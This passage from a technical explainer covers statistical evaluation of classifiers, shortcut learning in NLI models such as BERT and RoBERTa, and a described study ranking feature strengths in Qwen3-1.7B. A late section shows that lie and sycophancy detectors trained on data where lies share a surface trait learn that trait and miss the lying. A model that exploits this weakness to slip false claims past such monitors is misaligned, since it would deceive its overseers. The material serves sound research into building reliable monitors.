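This gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 7.6 points. If we ignored the pairing and combined the two models' separate standard errors, the interval would be 3.4 to 8.6 points. Pairing reduces the uncertainty because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and Miller (2024) calls this reduction "free" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Pairing isn't possible for the raw gap, which compares accuracy on two different sets of examples.

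These formulas assume that the test examples are independent. In MNLI, up to three hypotheses share a premise, and in SQuAD many questions share a passage. Miller's correction adds up the deviations within each cluster c of related examples before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

Here d̄ is the mean of d. On one reading-comprehension test, the corrected standard error for a single model's score was three times the ordinary one.

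An interval based only on test examples applies only to the two models that were trained. An interval for the effect of training on group a in general must also include the variation between seeds. If each training group has ten runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, seeds alone add a standard error of √(2²/10 + 2²/10) = 0.89 points, slightly more than the test examples do.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, devised a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that handles both sources at once. They designed it for sets of models with different pretraining seeds, but the same resampling works for fine-tuning seeds if the conclusion is limited to one pretrained model. Adapted to the target-referenced gap, it goes as follows:

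1. From the a-trained runs, draw as many as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the b-trained runs.
2. Draw test examples from group b with replacement, using the same draw for every run. If examples share a premise, draw whole premises.
3. Calculate the gap between the two sets of runs on this draw.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

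With very few runs the interval will be too narrow. Resampling three runs understates the seed part of the standard error by about 18%.

The full table of runs also allows many comparisons. Two directions, three labels and two references (the other model and the control) make twelve. If there are no real differences, one in twenty comparisons will, on average, look significant by chance at the 5% level. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares six language models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends pairing by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. An experimenter can reduce the problem by naming the main comparison before training.

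### Showing that accuracy is the same

For an irrelevant feature such as "!!", the experimenter hopes to find no gap. An ordinary significance test can't establish that there is none, because with too few test examples it may miss a real gap and let the model pass as invariant.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful gap. The experimenter chooses a margin m, the smallest gap that would matter, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is at least m in either direction. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

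Suppose that the margin is 2 points and that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the test examples. Here are three invented results for the target-referenced gap:

| Test examples | Observed gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.4 | −2.4 to 3.2 | −1.9 to 2.7 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | Not shown | Yes |
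| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes |

The first two experiments have the same gap, and neither finds a significant difference, but only the second supports a claim of invariance. The third finds a real difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard. This also happened in *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that compares models' accuracy in English and Korean. For four models, the difference was significant but within the benchmark's margin of 10 points.

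Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test examples needed. If p is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence takes

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²

when the true gap is zero. With p = 0.10 and a margin of 2 points, that is about 1,550 examples. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number to about 6,200, and any true gap above zero raises it further. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

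The margin has to be set first because a wide one can make almost any result look like invariance. With a margin of 10 points, the invented gap of 6 would count as equivalence, since its whole interval lies below 10. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin better. It uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than human raters typically disagree by. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points. For a group-invariance test, a natural starting point is the loss of accuracy that would change a decision about using the model.

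Showing equivalence takes more training runs when results vary between seeds. To account for this variation, the experimenter can use the 90% interval from the Multi-Bootstrap instead of one based on test examples alone. If runs vary as much as those of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a margin of 2 points would require about 60 runs per training group, even with unlimited test examples. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about four runs per group would be enough by the same approximation, though a few more would be prudent because four runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

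A claim that accuracy is the same on entailment, neutral and contradiction has to pass the equivalence test separately for each label, because a loss on one could otherwise cancel a gain on another. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that two models get the same examples right. Singh describes two compressed versions of one model whose accuracy on mathematics problems differed by only 0.58 points, although exactly one of them was right on 17.66% of the problems. Models trained with different seeds normally disagree on some examples too. On average, two of the 100 BERTs gave the same label to 93.1% of ordinary MNLI pairs. To find out whether the training group changes which examples a model gets right, an experimenter can therefore compare the disagreement between an a-trained and a b-trained model with the disagreement between two b-trained models.

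## What a gap between groups does and does not show

If a feature has the same value in every training example and the labels are balanced, a model cannot learn from those examples that the feature predicts the label. For example, if a model is trained only on reviews that end in "!!", half of them positive, the training data contains no reviews without "!!" for comparison. So even in a well-controlled group-invariance test, a gap doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut based on the feature during that training. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove much about a model trained on the whole dataset, where the feature may predict the label very well.

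### Three toy tasks

Three artificial tasks prove both points. They use sequences of ten whole numbers, adapted from Joshi and colleagues and grouped by whether they contain a 2. A 2 can occur only in the last eight places, so it never affects whether the first two numbers match.

- Matching task: the label is 1 if the first two numbers match and 0 if they don't. A 2 is equally common with both labels.
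- Reversal task: a 2 reverses the label, as in the dataset described earlier. Both labels are equally common in each group.
- Shortcut task: the label depends only on the match, but in the full dataset a 2 appears in 90% of the sequences with label 1 and 10% of those with label 0. For the group-invariance test, the experimenter balances the labels within each group.

The learner is idealised. It tries four kinds of rule in a fixed order and keeps the first that gets at least 90% of its training examples right:

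1. Always give the same answer.
2. Check for a 2.
3. Compare the first two numbers.
4. Combine both checks.

When the learner trains on one group, checking for a 2 is useless because the result is always the same. Comparing the first two numbers gets every training example right in all three tasks, so the learner keeps that rule. These are its accuracies, which are the same whichever group it trains on:

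| Task | Tested on the training group | Tested on the other group | Trained and tested on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 100% | 100% | 100%, comparing the first two numbers |
| Reversal | 100% | 0% | 100%, combining both checks |
| Shortcut | 100% | 100% | 90%, checking for a 2 |

In the reversal task, the raw gap and the target-referenced gap (which compares the model with one trained on the other group) are both 100 points. Yet the 2 was not correlated with the label, and the learner's rule does not use the 2.

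The same problem can arise with any learner. Write a rule as f(m, x), where m is 1 if the first two numbers match and x is 1 if the sequence contains a 2. If two rules f and g satisfy

f(m, 0) = g(m, 0) for both values of m

then they are equally accurate on every training set without a 2. But f(m, 1) and g(m, 1) may be opposites, in which case one rule can get every sequence with a 2 right while the other gets them all wrong. The training data can't settle which rule the learner ends up with, so that depends on which kinds of rule it favours.

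The shortcut task shows no gap, but the same learner uses the shortcut when it trains on the full dataset. That model scores 90% on each group, so comparing the two accuracies doesn't reveal the problem. The results also have to be broken down by label. Among sequences with a 2, the model is right on all those with label 1 and wrong on all those with label 0.

MNLI closely resembles the shortcut task, since most of its training pairs with full overlap are entailments and models trained on it learn to predict entailment for such pairs. Real networks don't always learn the shortcut, though. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, trained networks on coloured digits whose colour correlated with the label. Ordinary training worked well when shape predicted the label better than colour did. To find out whether a model has learned a shortcut,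 an experimenter needs a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the test.

### Five causes of a gap

A gap in a real experiment can have at least five causes, and several may contribute at once. Each cause has an observation that helps to distinguish it from the others.

- A rule that holds only in the training group. This is what happens in the reversal task, and to BERT when every SQuAD answer in its training data is in the first sentence. The experimenter can write down the suspected rule and count how many of the model's answers on the other group follow it. Accuracy may fall well below guessing, which is unlikely if the items are merely hard.
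- Missing knowledge. The model may not know that northern Canada is cold. If so, adding "Northern Canada is cold" to the premise should correct its answer. This also puts the word "cold" into the premise and raises the overlap, so a control should add the same word in an irrelevant sentence, such as "The soup is cold." If only the relevant sentence helps, the model probably lacked the fact.
- Harder items. A model trained on the other group also does poorly there, so the target-referenced gap is small even though the raw gap is large.
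- Unfamiliar input. The model fails when the experimenter adds the unfamiliar element to examples that it previously got right, even if the addition doesn't change their meaning.
- A preference from pretraining. A model may treat similar wording as a sign of similar meaning before anyone fine-tunes it, which the results of Rizwan and colleagues make plausible. The same tendency should then be visible before fine-tuning, and it should change if the experimenter starts from a differently pretrained model.

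The target-referenced gap is easier to observe, because it comes from the test itself, than differences between pretrained models, which take a lot of compute to compare and can have more than one cause. Four kinds of follow-up can narrow down the cause of a gap.

### Adding a few examples from the other group

The experimenter can give the model a little training on the examples it failed and see how quickly it improves. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, did this with models that had failed specially designed test sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

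| Accuracy on the difficult set | Accuracy on the original test | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a weakness that some exposure doesn't fix |
| Recovers or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their label proportions or accidental patterns |

They tried this on two NLI models from before BERT, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, after training both on MNLI. Most of the difficult sets consisted of altered MNLI pairs:

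| Difficult set | Result of further training |
|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM regained over 90% of the lost accuracy after 100 examples |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | The same |
| Spelling errors | Little recovery |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little recovery, though ESIM had lost only 2.5% |
| Pairs that require reasoning about numbers | Full recovery after 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for the other model, but a substantial loss on ordinary MNLI pairs |

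A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, so the models could evidently handle the added phrases once they had seen a few. The set with "and true is true" in the hypothesis is called "word overlap", but the addition usually lowers overlap as defined here. For example, when the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent", adding the phrase reduces the overlap from 3/6 to 3/10. The quick recovery is therefore stronger evidence about unfamiliar additions than about overlap.

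The result for numbers was suspicious because a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules got more than 80% of the set right. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs were neutral. The models could recover by learning such patterns, which would also explain why they got worse on ordinary pairs.

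A model can also recover without having learned the skill even when the labels lose no variety. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) generated number problems from templates. For example, the premise that a marriage lasted more than 7 years entails that it lasted more than 2 years and contradicts that it lasted less than 5. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, got 39.8% of such pairs right. After 10,000 training examples, it seemed to have learned the task, which would point to a lack of variety in MNLI by the criteria of Liu and colleagues.

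Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49, which amounts to a group-invariance test. BERT did much better on new pairs in that range than on pairs with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, where its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. The sentence templates were the same in training and testing, so unfamiliar grammar can't explain the difference. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT had mostly memorised how particular numbers compare.

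A similar experiment used sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". On grammatically simple sentences, BERT did well whether it had trained on simple or complex ones. On complex sentences, it did worse after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Changing the main verb made little difference. So BERT could apply what it had learned to new verbs, but less well to more complex sentences.

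An experimenter should therefore measure recovery on a second set that requires the same skill but differs in other ways, such as number range or sentence structure. The extra training should also include examples from both groups. In the reversal task, extra training only on sequences that contain a 2 would teach the learner the opposite rule, and its accuracy on sequences without a 2 would fall from 100% to 0%. This would look like a conflict between datasets, although a single rule fits both groups. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group would teach the learner that rule.

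Quick recovery on a varied set suggests that the model had learned a rule specific to its training group or did badly because the input was unfamiliar. Recovery should be slower if the model lacks knowledge, because an example about Canada's climate doesn't teach it anything about tax law. There is reason to expect only partial recovery on low-overlap entailments, since even models trained on all of MNLI do worse on them.

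### Editing the feature in single texts

Changing the feature in one text at a time shows whether a trained model responds to it. In the toy tasks, adding or removing a 2 has these effects:

| Model | Effect on the model's answer | Effect on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Matching task, trained on one group | None | None |
| Reversal task, trained on one group | None | Reverses it |
| Shortcut task, trained on the full dataset | Reverses it | None |

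In the reversal task, editing the inputs shows that the model relies too little on the feature, although a gap between groups might suggest that it relies too much. The edits also identify the model that uses the shortcut, which the group-invariance test missed because that test trains different models. An experimenter who wants to understand a particular model should therefore edit its inputs directly.

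If the feature is necessary, a changed prediction may be correct. The experimenter needs the correct label of the edited text to check whether the prediction changes when the label does.

Joshi and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can mishandle a word like "not". It may predict a negative label whenever the word appears, because the two occurred together in training. Or it may never have learned how the word interacts with others, as in a double negation. A test set containing both single and double negations would help distinguish these problems. A model with the first problem labels both kinds negative, while a model with only the second labels the single negations correctly.

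### Sorting the errors

The groups may also differ in a feature that the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose we add a second symbol, 7, to the matching task. In the training group, every sequence with label 1 contains a 7 and no sequence with label 0 does. In the other group, the 7 matches the label only 90% of the time. A learner that predicts the label from the 7 instead of comparing the first two numbers will score 100% on its training group and 90% on the other. The 7 causes this 10-point gap, not the 2 that defines the groups.

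The errors point to the cause, because among sequences with label 1 in the other group, the learner gets right exactly those that contain a 7. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) proves a more general version of this for features whose correlation with the label differs between two sets of data. When a classifier is trained on one set and tested on the other, under the paper's assumptions, examples with the same label are on average more alike in those features if the classifier got both right than if it got one right and the other wrong. For example, if a classifier tells camels from cows by the background, the camels it recognises will tend to be in deserts and the ones it misses on grass.

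Bao and colleagues stress that the comparison has to stay within one label. Here is an invented example of what can go wrong otherwise, where negation has no effect on the model's errors:

| Correct label | Right | Wrong | Share with negation among right answers | Share with negation among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 150 | 150 | 10% | 10% |
| Contradiction | 270 | 30 | 40% | 40% |
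| Both together | 420 | 180 | 29% | 15% |

In the last row, negation seems to help the model. In fact, the model just does better on contradictions, which contain more negation.

Sorting works only if the model used the second feature. Creager tested a related method, which divides the training data according to a model's reliance on a shortcut. It failed on the coloured digits when colour was less predictive than shape, which was also when ordinary training did well. A feature that is more common among the errors isn't necessarily their cause. Long hypotheses, for instance, may be more common among the errors because they more often require outside knowledge. To check whether a suspected feature causes the errors, the experimenter can match the groups on it, or edit it, and repeat the test.

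### Whether the training data could have taught the rule

A gap is poor evidence of a model's weakness if no learner could have worked out the correct rule from the training group. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formalise this condition in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a task as a tree of small functions, each combining the results of those below it. A simple baseline learner memorises each function's output for each input. A training set is fair if this learner can learn the whole task perfectly from it, which happens if every function receives every possible input at least once during training.

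The simplest example uses logical statements built from true (T), false (F), "not", and an operator "same" that changes nothing. An arrow means "if … then", and a statement with an arrow is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false.

| Training statements | Test statements |
|---|---|
| T → same F | T → not T |
| T → not F | T → same T |
| F → not T | F → not F |
| F → same T | F → same F |

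The four training statements give the arrow all four combinations of true and false, and they give "not" and "same" both possible inputs, which is enough to work out the test statements. For "T → not T", the third training statement shows that "not T" is false, and the first shows that "T → F" is false. The learner has to see the result of every step during training, not only the final answer.

Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger NLI task from artificial sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "not". They trained six kinds of network on 500,000 pairs that met their condition, and gave them the correct relations between matching phrases as well as between whole sentences. Four standard networks at the time scored between 47% and 54% on new pairs, where guessing would score 33%, although one of them had learned 98.4% of its training pairs. Two networks designed to combine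 the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase scored 80.2% and 90.3%. The baseline learner got everything right after the same training, so the data contained enough information to solve the task. When the researchers withheld the relations between phrases, which made the task unfair by their definition, all six networks failed.

These networks had no pretraining, so their scores don't indicate how current models would perform. But the condition applies directly to group-invariance tests. In the reversal task, the function that combines the match with the 2 receives only two of its four possible inputs during training, so the test is unfair. A test is unfair in this way whenever the label depends on the feature and the model has no other information about how. When the feature is irrelevant to the label, training on one group can be fair if that group covers everything else the task requires.

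For natural text, nobody can list every function and input, and a pretrained model may have learned the missing part before fine-tuning. The restriction on verbs in HANS is a practical approximation. McCoy and colleagues also considered whether the models or the training data caused the failures on HANS. SPINN, a network that receives each sentence's grammatical structure, did better on some HANS pairs than two other networks after the same training, so MNLI must contain some useful information. BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong, although other research had shown that it can match verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that much of the problem was that training on MNLI did too little to make the models use the information they had. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the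 failures, which supports this conclusion.

### Two tests of overlap that disagree

As mentioned earlier, RoBERTa-large did much worse on the non-entailed pairs in HANS than on those with high overlap in MNLI. The full results from Joshi and colleagues, in percent, include entailed pairs and a second model:

| Model | Test | Entailed pairs | Other pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2 | 12.9 | 86.3 |
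| BERT-base | High-overlap MNLI | 96.4 | 82.5 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9 | 56.2 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | High-overlap MNLI | 97.1 | 93.6 | 3.5 |

If the last column measured reliance on overlap, RoBERTa-large would appear to rely on it heavily when tested on HANS and hardly at all when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute this difference to the sentences in the two datasets. Many non-entailed pairs in HANS require the model to understand passives or words like "probably", and such pairs are rare in MNLI.

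The results for individual sentence types fit this explanation. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT got 39% right when the premise was like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis like "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. In both types, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that used only this overlap would do equally badly on both.

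The amount of overlap probably matters too. Overlap in the MNLI pairs starts just above 0.8, while every HANS pair has full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at full overlap even without templates. Comparing HANS with only the full-overlap pairs in MNLI would help separate the two explanations, although the development set may have too few non-entailed pairs with full overlap for a precise result.

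RoBERTa-large does better than BERT-base on both tests, but the results differ on how serious the remaining problem is. How serious it is for a particular use depends on which kinds of sentences occur there.

### Conclusions that each result permits

The table assumes that the experiment has enough runs and test examples to support the result in the first column.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
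|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy in both directions and on every label | Training on either group is enough for the other | Whether a model trained on the full dataset uses the feature as a shortcut |
| A raw gap but no target-referenced gap | The other group is harder for this kind of model | Why it is harder |
| A target-referenced gap for an irrelevant feature added at random | The model doesn't handle the change in the feature well | Whether unfamiliar input or a preference from pretraining is the cause |
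| A target-referenced gap for a necessary feature | Training on one group doesn't prepare the model fully for the other | Whether it learned too narrow a rule or lacks knowledge |
| Quick recovery on a varied set, with no loss on the original group | The training group lacked something that the model can easily learn | Whether the model had used a shortcut before |
| Recovery only on examples like the added ones | The model learned patterns specific to those examples | Whether more varied training would teach the skill |
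| Little recovery after many varied examples from both groups | A lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole gap | Whether the items, the model or the training method is responsible |
| Predictions change when an edit changes only an irrelevant feature | This model uses the feature | How often that causes errors in use |
| Within one label, a second feature is more common among the errors | The second feature may explain part of the gap | Whether it causes the errors |
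| Failure when the training data leave the rule undetermined | The model didn't happen to choose the intended rule | Whether it could learn that rule from sufficient data |
| Two tests of the same feature disagree | The result depends on something besides the feature | Which difference between the tests matters |

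## Training where two features coincide and testing where they separate

A group-invariance test can miss a shortcut, as it did in the toy shortcut task. In a related design, the surface feature and the intended feature agree on every training example, so either one predicts the label perfectly. The model is then tested on examples where the two conflict, and its answers show which feature it learned.

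Suppose we want a classifier that tells computer code from prose, but all our code comes with Spanish text and all our prose is in English. The training data then fill only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test: X if the model learned language, Y if it learned code |
| English | Test: Y if the model learned language, X if it learned code | Training, label Y |

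Suppose every training example labeled X is Spanish code and every other example is English prose. "X means Spanish" and "X means code" both fit all of these examples, so accuracy on more examples of the same two kinds doesn't show which rule the model uses. We can find out by testing it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give different labels.

An experimenter can also make two features coincide by filtering existing text. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this with restaurant reviews. It trains on 4,038 reviews, keeping positive ones that mention the ambiance and negative ones that don't, and sets aside 4,279 counterexamples for testing. Filtering is easy, but texts that differ in a natural feature may also differ in other properties, such as length, and the test reviews won't separate those properties from ambiance.

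### How it differs from training on one group

| | Training on one group | Training where two features coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Surface feature in training | Has one value throughout | Changes whenever the label changes |
| Link to the label in training | None, if the labels are balanced | Perfect |
| Test examples | Have the other value | Combine the two features in new ways |
| High accuracy on the intended task | Training on one group is enough for the other | The model learned the intended feature |
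| Low accuracy on the intended task | Several possible causes, including harder items and missing knowledge | Far below 50%: the model learned the surface feature. Near 50%: it may use both features or neither |

The result of the second design is easier to interpret because both values of each feature occur in training, and only the combinations are new. Hard or unfamiliar examples might push a two-label classifier toward 50% accuracy, but they are unlikely to make it give the opposite answer nearly every time.

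By the standard of Geiger and colleagues, though, this would be an unfair test of whether the model can learn the task, so even a score of 0% isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The test measures the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn one rule rather than another when the data allow both. "Preference" below refers only to this tendency.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses "predictivity" for the share of examples in which a feature matches the label, and "availability" for how easily a model can extract and use the feature. When two features coincide, both have a predictivity of 1, so a model's preference for one has to come from something like availability. Availability is much harder to define. Researchers have measured it by how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, or by how well a simple classifier can detect the feature before training.

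A developer who has only formal reviews and wants to classify casual ones should train on one group, because the model will face the same situation in use. A developer who suspects a hidden correlation in the training data should instead train on examples where the two features coincide. Such correlations occur in practice, as the effect of LaTeX on Tülu 3 shows. Murray and colleagues also report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. They attribute this to a similar coincidence in the training data.

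Training data in which the two features always coincide is an extreme case. MNLI, for example, has some pairs with full word overlap but no entailment. A model that learns a surface feature when there are no exceptions might not learn it when there are a few hundred, so a developer who wants to forecast what a model will learn from real data should include as many exceptions as that data has. The design also requires all four combinations of the two features to be possible. It can't separate "the hypothesis repeats the premise word for word" from entailment, because a sentence always entails itself.

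### Earlier experiments

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this design to study how pretraining changes which features a model prefers. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". The test sentences reversed the order of "the" and "a". RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favored grammatical features fairly regularly but still often learned the surface feature. Versions pretrained for the study on a billion words or fewer mostly learned the surface feature. Most of these could detect the grammatical features perfectly when nothing else predicted the label, so they lacked only the preference. Checking this matters in any experiment of this kind, because a model can't prefer a feature it can't detect.

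Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a fine-tuned model would prefer. They measured how easily a classifier could extract each feature from the pretrained model, using the bit-counting method described earlier. Then they added counterexamples to the training data until the fine-tuned model used the intended feature almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the surface feature, the smaller the share of counterexamples the model needed. For BERT, the rank correlation was −0.82 over 20 pairs of features. They note that this correlation doesn't establish that ease of extraction causes the preference.

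Later work extended the design to other ways of teaching a model a task. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias when training uses rewards instead of labels. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) put examples with two coinciding features into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. On MNLI, the original GPT-3 model tended to use surface features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to use entailment. On film and product sentiment, both versions tended to use sentiment rather than features such as sentence length.

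### One strength score for each feature

In August 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a much larger experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They defined 37 features, each with two opposite values. Some describe style, such as confident or hedged wording. Others describe content, such as whether a passage contains a false claim or whether a reply is sycophantic (goes along with a user's error). A third kind is mechanical changes, such as planting the word "walnut" or writing in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits.

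These 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build all four combinations for 663 of them. They trained on each of those 663 pairs in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which makes 1,326 contests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, each with assigned values for the two features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled each feature separately to check that the passage had those values. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so the topic didn't reveal the label.

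The researchers trained two main kinds of classifier. One was the whole model, fine-tuned to answer X or Y after each passage. The other was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text), averaged over the whole passage. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

To measure the outcome of a contest between features A and B, they used log-odds:

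ℓ = ln( P(answer that fits A) / P(answer that fits B) )

D(A, B) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-odds in the two test combinations. D is positive if the classifier relies on A and negative if it relies on B. The unit is the nat, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In an invented example, the classifier gives Spanish prose a 98% chance of being X, so ℓ₁ = ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9. It gives English code a 90% chance of being Y, so ℓ₂ = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. Both values favor language, and their average is 3.0 nats. In the real experiment, the fine-tuned model also relied on language.

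The main finding is that one number per feature, its strength s, accounts for most of these results:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs, and predicted which feature would win in the missing pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

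When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. If preferences had instead gone in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors, no single score per feature could have predicted them.

The order was similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the rank correlation between Qwen3-1.7B and each of four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

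### Why lying is a weak feature

Leetspeak and language, which both affect a passage from beginning to end, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for training a classifier to detect lies, because if the lies in the training data share almost any other property, the classifier will probably learn that property instead.

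One experiment tested whether a fine-tuned model classified passages by lying or by emotional tone. In training, the emotional passages were also the false ones. One test passage had a flat tone, but every sentence in it was false, including the claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic, installed in 1812 by "Emperor Neptune VII", cause the tides. The model classified the passage by its tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

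For probes, the researchers can largely explain the strengths. Let a be the average change in the activations when a passage has feature A instead of its opposite, and b the same for feature B. In training, the two features change together, so the averages of the two classes differ by a + b, and a simple linear probe uses roughly that direction. A test passage with A but not B lies (a − b)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is therefore

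(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 2.5 in favor of A. The score favors the feature that changes the activations more, and its size is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, as the strength scores require. Real activations don't add up so neatly, but the size of the change predicted a feature's strength well for probes.

A feature's effect on the average activations predicted its strength less well for fine-tuning than for probes. Planted words and other mechanical marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than this effect suggested, possibly because fine-tuning can teach a model to look for a mark that occurs only once. The probe and fine-tuning rankings of the 37 features had a rank correlation of 0.63, so a result for probes is only a rough guide to fine-tuning.

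A low score can also mean that the model fails to detect the feature. A model with 1.7 billion parameters may not know enough facts to recognise many false claims. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. To settle the question for lying, an experimenter needs a control run in which lying is the only feature that predicts the label.

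### What changes the outcome

The simplest remedy is to name the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, this usually made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature, including in most cases where it had previously favored the other one. In Qwen3.6-27B, this worked even when the named feature was lying. Naming a feature that was already very strong sometimes weakened it slightly. The instruction barely affected the probes, even though it came before the passage and could have changed the activations.

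Similarly, making the losing feature more pronounced in the text moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of the near ties, but moved probes by only 0.22 nats.

Reversing the correlation sometimes changes which feature a model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The same happened with sycophancy and hedging. Assigning each feature a single strength can't explain these reversals, and the researchers couldn't find their cause. Reversals were rare with probes. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model should therefore train on both pairings before concluding that it tends to learn one feature over the other.

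To break the coincidence, the researchers added counterexamples from the two missing combinations of features, labelled by the weaker feature. They found that the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues couldn't have distinguished the effects of number and share, because the two rose together in their experiments. If this finding holds generally, adding ordinary data does little harm as long as the counterexamples remain in the training set.

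A developer may have counterexamples of only one kind. The researchers simulated this by adding a third combination to the training data and testing on the fourth. With code as the intended feature, the third could be English code, labelled X. That rules out "X means Spanish", but it leaves another wrong rule:

| Passage | Training label | "Code" | "Spanish" | "Spanish or code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
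| Spanish code | X | X | X | X |
| English prose | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| English code | X | X | Y | X |
| Spanish prose | None (test only) | Y | X | X |

A model that learns "Spanish or code" gets all three training combinations right but still fails on Spanish prose. Adding the third combination can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended rule.

Across the 663 pairs, adding one kind of counterexample to the training data moved nearly every result 10 to 20 nats toward the intended feature, and the classifier got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the original gap in strength between the two features was more than about 12.7 nats. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The counterexamples made hardly any difference when the competing feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak.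 One kind of counterexample is therefore often not enough for a lie detector, and the training data should include both truthful passages with the surface feature and lies without it.

### Near ties and doubts about the data

When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that used neither and gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

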